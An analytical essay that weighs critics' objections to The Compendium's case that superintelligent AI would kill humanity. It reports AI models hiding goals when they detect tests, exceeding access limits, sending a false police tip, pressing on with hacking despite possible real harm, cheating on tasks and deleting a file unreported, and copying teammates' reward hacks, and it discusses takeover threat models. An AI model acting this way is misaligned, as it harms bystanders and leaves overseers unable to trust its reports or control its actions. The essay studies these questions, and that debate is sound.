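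In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity. Whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up that gain depends on the form of its preferences. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight *w* and everything else a weight of 1 − *w*, and divides all its resources between the two. If each extra unit of resources is always worth as much as the last, the AI devotes everything to whichever has the greater weight. Humans then get nothing whenever *w* is below one half, so even a modest difference in values is fatal. If the value of each use rises only with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, the best division gives humans exactly the share *w*. A weight of one billionth would then set aside enough resources to spare humanity,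 even at the top of Christiano's range.

We can't infer from the difficulty of alignment which of these forms an AI's preferences would take. Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans. But he expects such an AI would build a version of humanity more to its own taste, and he counts that as killing us.

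## Why critics think superintelligence might not cause extinction

Soares's argument starts after people have lost control to an AI whose goals nobody chose. Many of The Compendium's critics think this may never happen, because humans could keep directing AI however powerful it becomes, or because AIs would gain power slowly and by legal means. Others accept that humanity may lose control but doubt that everyone would then die.

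### Whether people could keep directing powerful AI

Meme Machine, the commenter who compared AI with generals and dump trucks, meant the comparison as grounds for optimism and sees no reason why a powerful AI would lack a "cockpit" from which someone steers it. Meme Machine also doubts that an AI would suddenly kill the people its developers had given it the goal of serving, since even today's models can interpret orders with nuance. In Meme Machine's view, The Compendium relies on an outdated picture of AI as a machine that single-mindedly maximises a badly written formula, whereas real chatbots behave much more like people.

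That is a fair objection to stories in which an AI destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally, but The Compendium's argument doesn't depend on them. Someone can understand a rule and still break it, so a model's understanding of our orders is little evidence that it will follow them once it has a choice.

Obedience in an army depends partly on what soldiers expect to happen. Soldiers who would report a general's treasonous order in a country where coups never succeed may fear the general more than the government in a country with a history of coups. An AI might likewise obey only because disobedience wouldn't work, in which case it will behave well only while it is weak. If it instead obeys because it shares its developers' aims, its record is good evidence of how it will behave later. The two kinds of AI could behave identically until they became powerful, and Meme Machine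 offers no way to tell them apart.

Developers try to distinguish models that hide harmful goals from those that have none by staging chances to do harm. Anthropic found leading models taking harmful actions in staged scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. But models can recognise that a scenario is staged. In 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from such tests of its model Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in "real extreme situations". *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) argues that smarter models will hide their actual goals when they recognise a test. There is much less evidence that models hide their goals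 than that they recognise tests, but a model that did hide harmful goals would score as well as one that had none.

Models also misbehave in less contrived settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, sent a sensitive form to a real website, or got around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact on the world, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed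 Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Anthropic considers those cases much less serious than the ones it disclosed in July and September 2026, in which Claude took part in hacking exercises and acted against real systems. Claude never strayed from the exercise or tried to conceal its actions, and it sometimes tried to stop. But when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

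That finding comes closest to the indifference The Compendium predicts, since the model put its task ahead of possible harm to strangers. But the harm was to computer systems, and a model with no concern for outsiders would have had little reason to try to stop in the other cases. The false police tip looks more like thoughtlessness. Claude followed its instructions literally and didn't consider the detectives and the family the tip would affect, which is a real fault, though people have it too.

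The security company Gray Swan measures a milder kind of misbehaviour across many models. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, researchers give AI agents ordinary tasks and record how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

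The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sums up the worry. As a worry about reliability, it is reasonable, because even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. But nobody's life depends on these tasks, so the scores can't show what an agent would do if finishing a job meant killing someone, just as a colleague's padded expenses don't show that he is indifferent to murder.

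The spread of the scores also counts against the idea that misbehaviour simply comes with intelligence. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, so training evidently makes a large difference. But the incidents and scores do show that developers still can't reliably get the behaviour they intend. The controls that Meme Machine compares to a cockpit exist, but some are unreliable, and nobody has tried them on a machine that could overpower its operators.

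Even if humans had perfect control of AI, only a few people could direct it. Humanity could avoid extinction, but those few could still leave everyone else powerless.

### Whether laws, rivals and trade would restrain AIs

The commenter who doubted that a billion copies of an AI would act as a unified force thinks AIs are more likely to gain power lawfully than through a coup because, like human plotters, they would have to avoid detection and then keep the power they seized. AIs could acquire legal rights, earn money and take on more of the work of government while institutions adapted to them.

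The commenter fully expects artificial minds to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but argues that people would be better placed among AIs than stray dogs are among people, because they could talk to the AIs, trade with them and perhaps enhance their own minds. The AIs' laws would also descend from human laws, whereas dogs had no part in making ours.

The obvious reply is that copies of one model differ from citizens or soldiers, because a developer can retrain the model once and send the change to millions of copies, which then have very similar values. How much this matters depends on how many different models share power. If a dozen companies run rival AIs with different goals, each company's copies may work well together while the groups distrust one another. In the hacking incidents, Claude acted as a single copy and never tried to coordinate with other agents, but the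 task didn't require coordination.

Many people hope that AIs would monitor each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after they saw a teammate cheat successfully, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

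These agents were copying a shortcut, which is much easier than planning a coup. But the experiments weaken the comparison with a human army, in which a bad order fails because enough soldiers report it. In the experiments, misconduct by one agent mostly led others to copy it. AIs could therefore come to misbehave in the same way without agreeing to.

Rivalry between powerful parties also does not necessarily protect weaker ones. European empires fought each other and still left their native allies out of the deals they reached. Competing AIs might do the same to humans, especially if each wanted land and energy more than human allies.

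A more serious reason for hope is that a superintelligence could profit from trading with humans. According to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the stronger one can concentrate on the tasks where its advantage is largest. But the theory assumes that each side keeps what it owns, and a superintelligence might be able to take what humans own.

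Suppose a plot of land supports one person, whose work is worth 10 a year to an AI, while machines on the same plot would do work worth 1,000. If the law protects the person's ownership of the land, the AI has to offer rent, and the person could live very well on it. Without that protection, the AI is at least 990 a year better off taking the land than employing the person. One commenter compared this to the enclosures in England, when landowners fenced off common land because they wanted the land more than the villagers' labour. An AI also has less reason to hire people because it can make more workers by copying.

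The argument from trade depends on the argument from law. A critic of The Compendium could say that AIs with different goals would need property rights among themselves, and that each would hesitate to let the others rob the weakest owners for fear of being robbed next. This might well protect humans for a while, but it would work less well if the AIs could tell which owners were dangerous to rob, and humans would be easy to recognise as weak. Another commenter pointed out that if we expect AIs to obey the law even when breaking it would serve them better, we are assuming that developers have nearly solved alignment.

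If power passes gradually and lawfully, The Compendium is wrong about how humanity loses control, and people will have years to notice and object. But the outcome might be much the same. Once AIs did most of the work and robots did the fighting, whoever directed them could change the law bit by bit until people had roughly the status of pets.

### Whether losing control would mean dying

Humans kept like pets would still be alive, but arguments about AI often blur the distinction between losing power and going extinct. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded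 the company AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They certainly disagree, but we can't tell from their estimates by how much unless both mean the same catastrophe. The term "disempowerment" is no clearer. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses it mainly to mean perpetual oppression or extinction, which leaves out a future in which people have no power but live comfortably.

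An AI with a slight concern for humans might give them such a future, because doing so would take very little of its resources. The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for our planet and lose only that fraction of the light. This fraction falls within Christiano's range, so a very faint concern for humans would be enough if the AI divided its resources among its aims.

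Training makes some preference of this kind fairly likely. Models learn from human writing, and developers reward them for considerate behaviour, so it would be odd if none of this remained. However, one commenter cautioned that models first learn to imitate every kind of character in their training text and only later learn to avoid the bad ones, so the considerate character may be a role that a model can drop.

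Surviving superintelligence would not guarantee humans a good life. A reader of Linch's essay observed that people keep billions of pigs alive on factory farms, where the pigs do not live well.

### What RAND found about ways to kill everyone

Killing every human is also harder than it sounds. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on national security, examined scenarios in which AI used each of three existing dangers against humanity: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the study concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. It found that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were the bigger threat.

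Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained the result in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. People are so numerous and widespread that even a terrible disaster tends to leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, more than enough to sustain the species if they could find food and locate each other.

RAND researchers thought AI could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Leahy and colleagues would dispute that these conditions are necessary. They expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to acquire access and authority for itself, and they think it could cause harm without wanting to.

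The RAND study is most relevant to an AI that has only just escaped control and is limited to roughly today's technology. Such an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, and it would be foolish to try, because it would still need people to run the power stations and make its chips. A critic objected to RAND's assumption that robots would need much more development before they could spread pathogens. That assumption is sensible for the near future, but an intelligence explosion might produce those robots quickly.

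The study is much weaker evidence about godlike AI. People survive in RAND's scenarios because some places escape the fallout or the infection, and an attacker would have to hunt the survivors down. Nowhere on Earth would escape if an AI froze the planet by enclosing the Sun. RAND's researchers could study only methods that people already understand, while The Compendium is about an AI that would discover others. But relying on undiscovered methods makes the prediction of extinction hard to test. If an unknown weapon could overcome any limit on known ones, the case for extinction has to rest on the AI's goals.

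### Whether a fuller case fills the gap

Linch's February 2026 essay is a good place to look for an account of what the AI would want. Its argument has four steps: companies are building AIs that will outdo people at nearly every economically or militarily relevant task; many of these AIs will pursue goals in the real world; nobody can specify or verify those goals; and "this can all end very badly".

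Linch argues the second step particularly well. Companies and armies have strong reasons to make AI pursue goals doggedly, though Meme Machine doubts that it will. An AI that gives brilliant advice about a factory is useful, but one that runs the factory, hires the staff and improves the layout is worth far more. Armies will often prefer drones that make their own plans, because waiting for a human to approve each move is slow. These incentives don't determine what goals AIs will have, but they make it unlikely that AIs will only give advice.

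The essay also gives two reasons why such AIs might kill people. They might do it as a precaution against a rival superintelligence, as Soares also argued. Or people might die as a side effect, for example because data centres run better on a colder planet or without an atmosphere.

The first of these reasons could apply even to an AI that cared somewhat about people, since it might kill them if it thought they threatened something it cared about more. But this motive is strongest while the AI is weak, which is also when killing everyone is hardest, for the reasons RAND gave. Disabling a few chip factories would then be a much easier precaution. Once the AI is so powerful that nobody can resist it, it can stop people from building a rival by keeping chips away from them. Linch allows for alternatives to killing everyone, writing that the AIs may kill people "or otherwise decapitate human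 capabilities".

Killing humanity as a side effect, by contrast, becomes easy once the AI can remake a planet. But by then the AI could also spare us while giving up almost nothing, so it would have to care about us hardly at all. Linch doesn't show that the difficulty of alignment would leave an AI that indifferent. The essay describes AIs whose goals are "at least somewhat different" from ours, and later only slightly different. Linch concludes that humanity would not get what it wants and that people might die, which is a more careful conclusion than The Compendium's.

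Linch's most worrying example may be a war between AIs in which people die as bystanders, which the essay mentions only in passing. An AI without rivals can spare the half a billionth of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. An AI in a close fight with another one might not be able to make even small concessions to humans, because it would lose ground if it spared their farms and cities and its rival didn't. The rivalry that critics hope will restrain AIs could then kill people even if every AI involved would rather have kept them alive.
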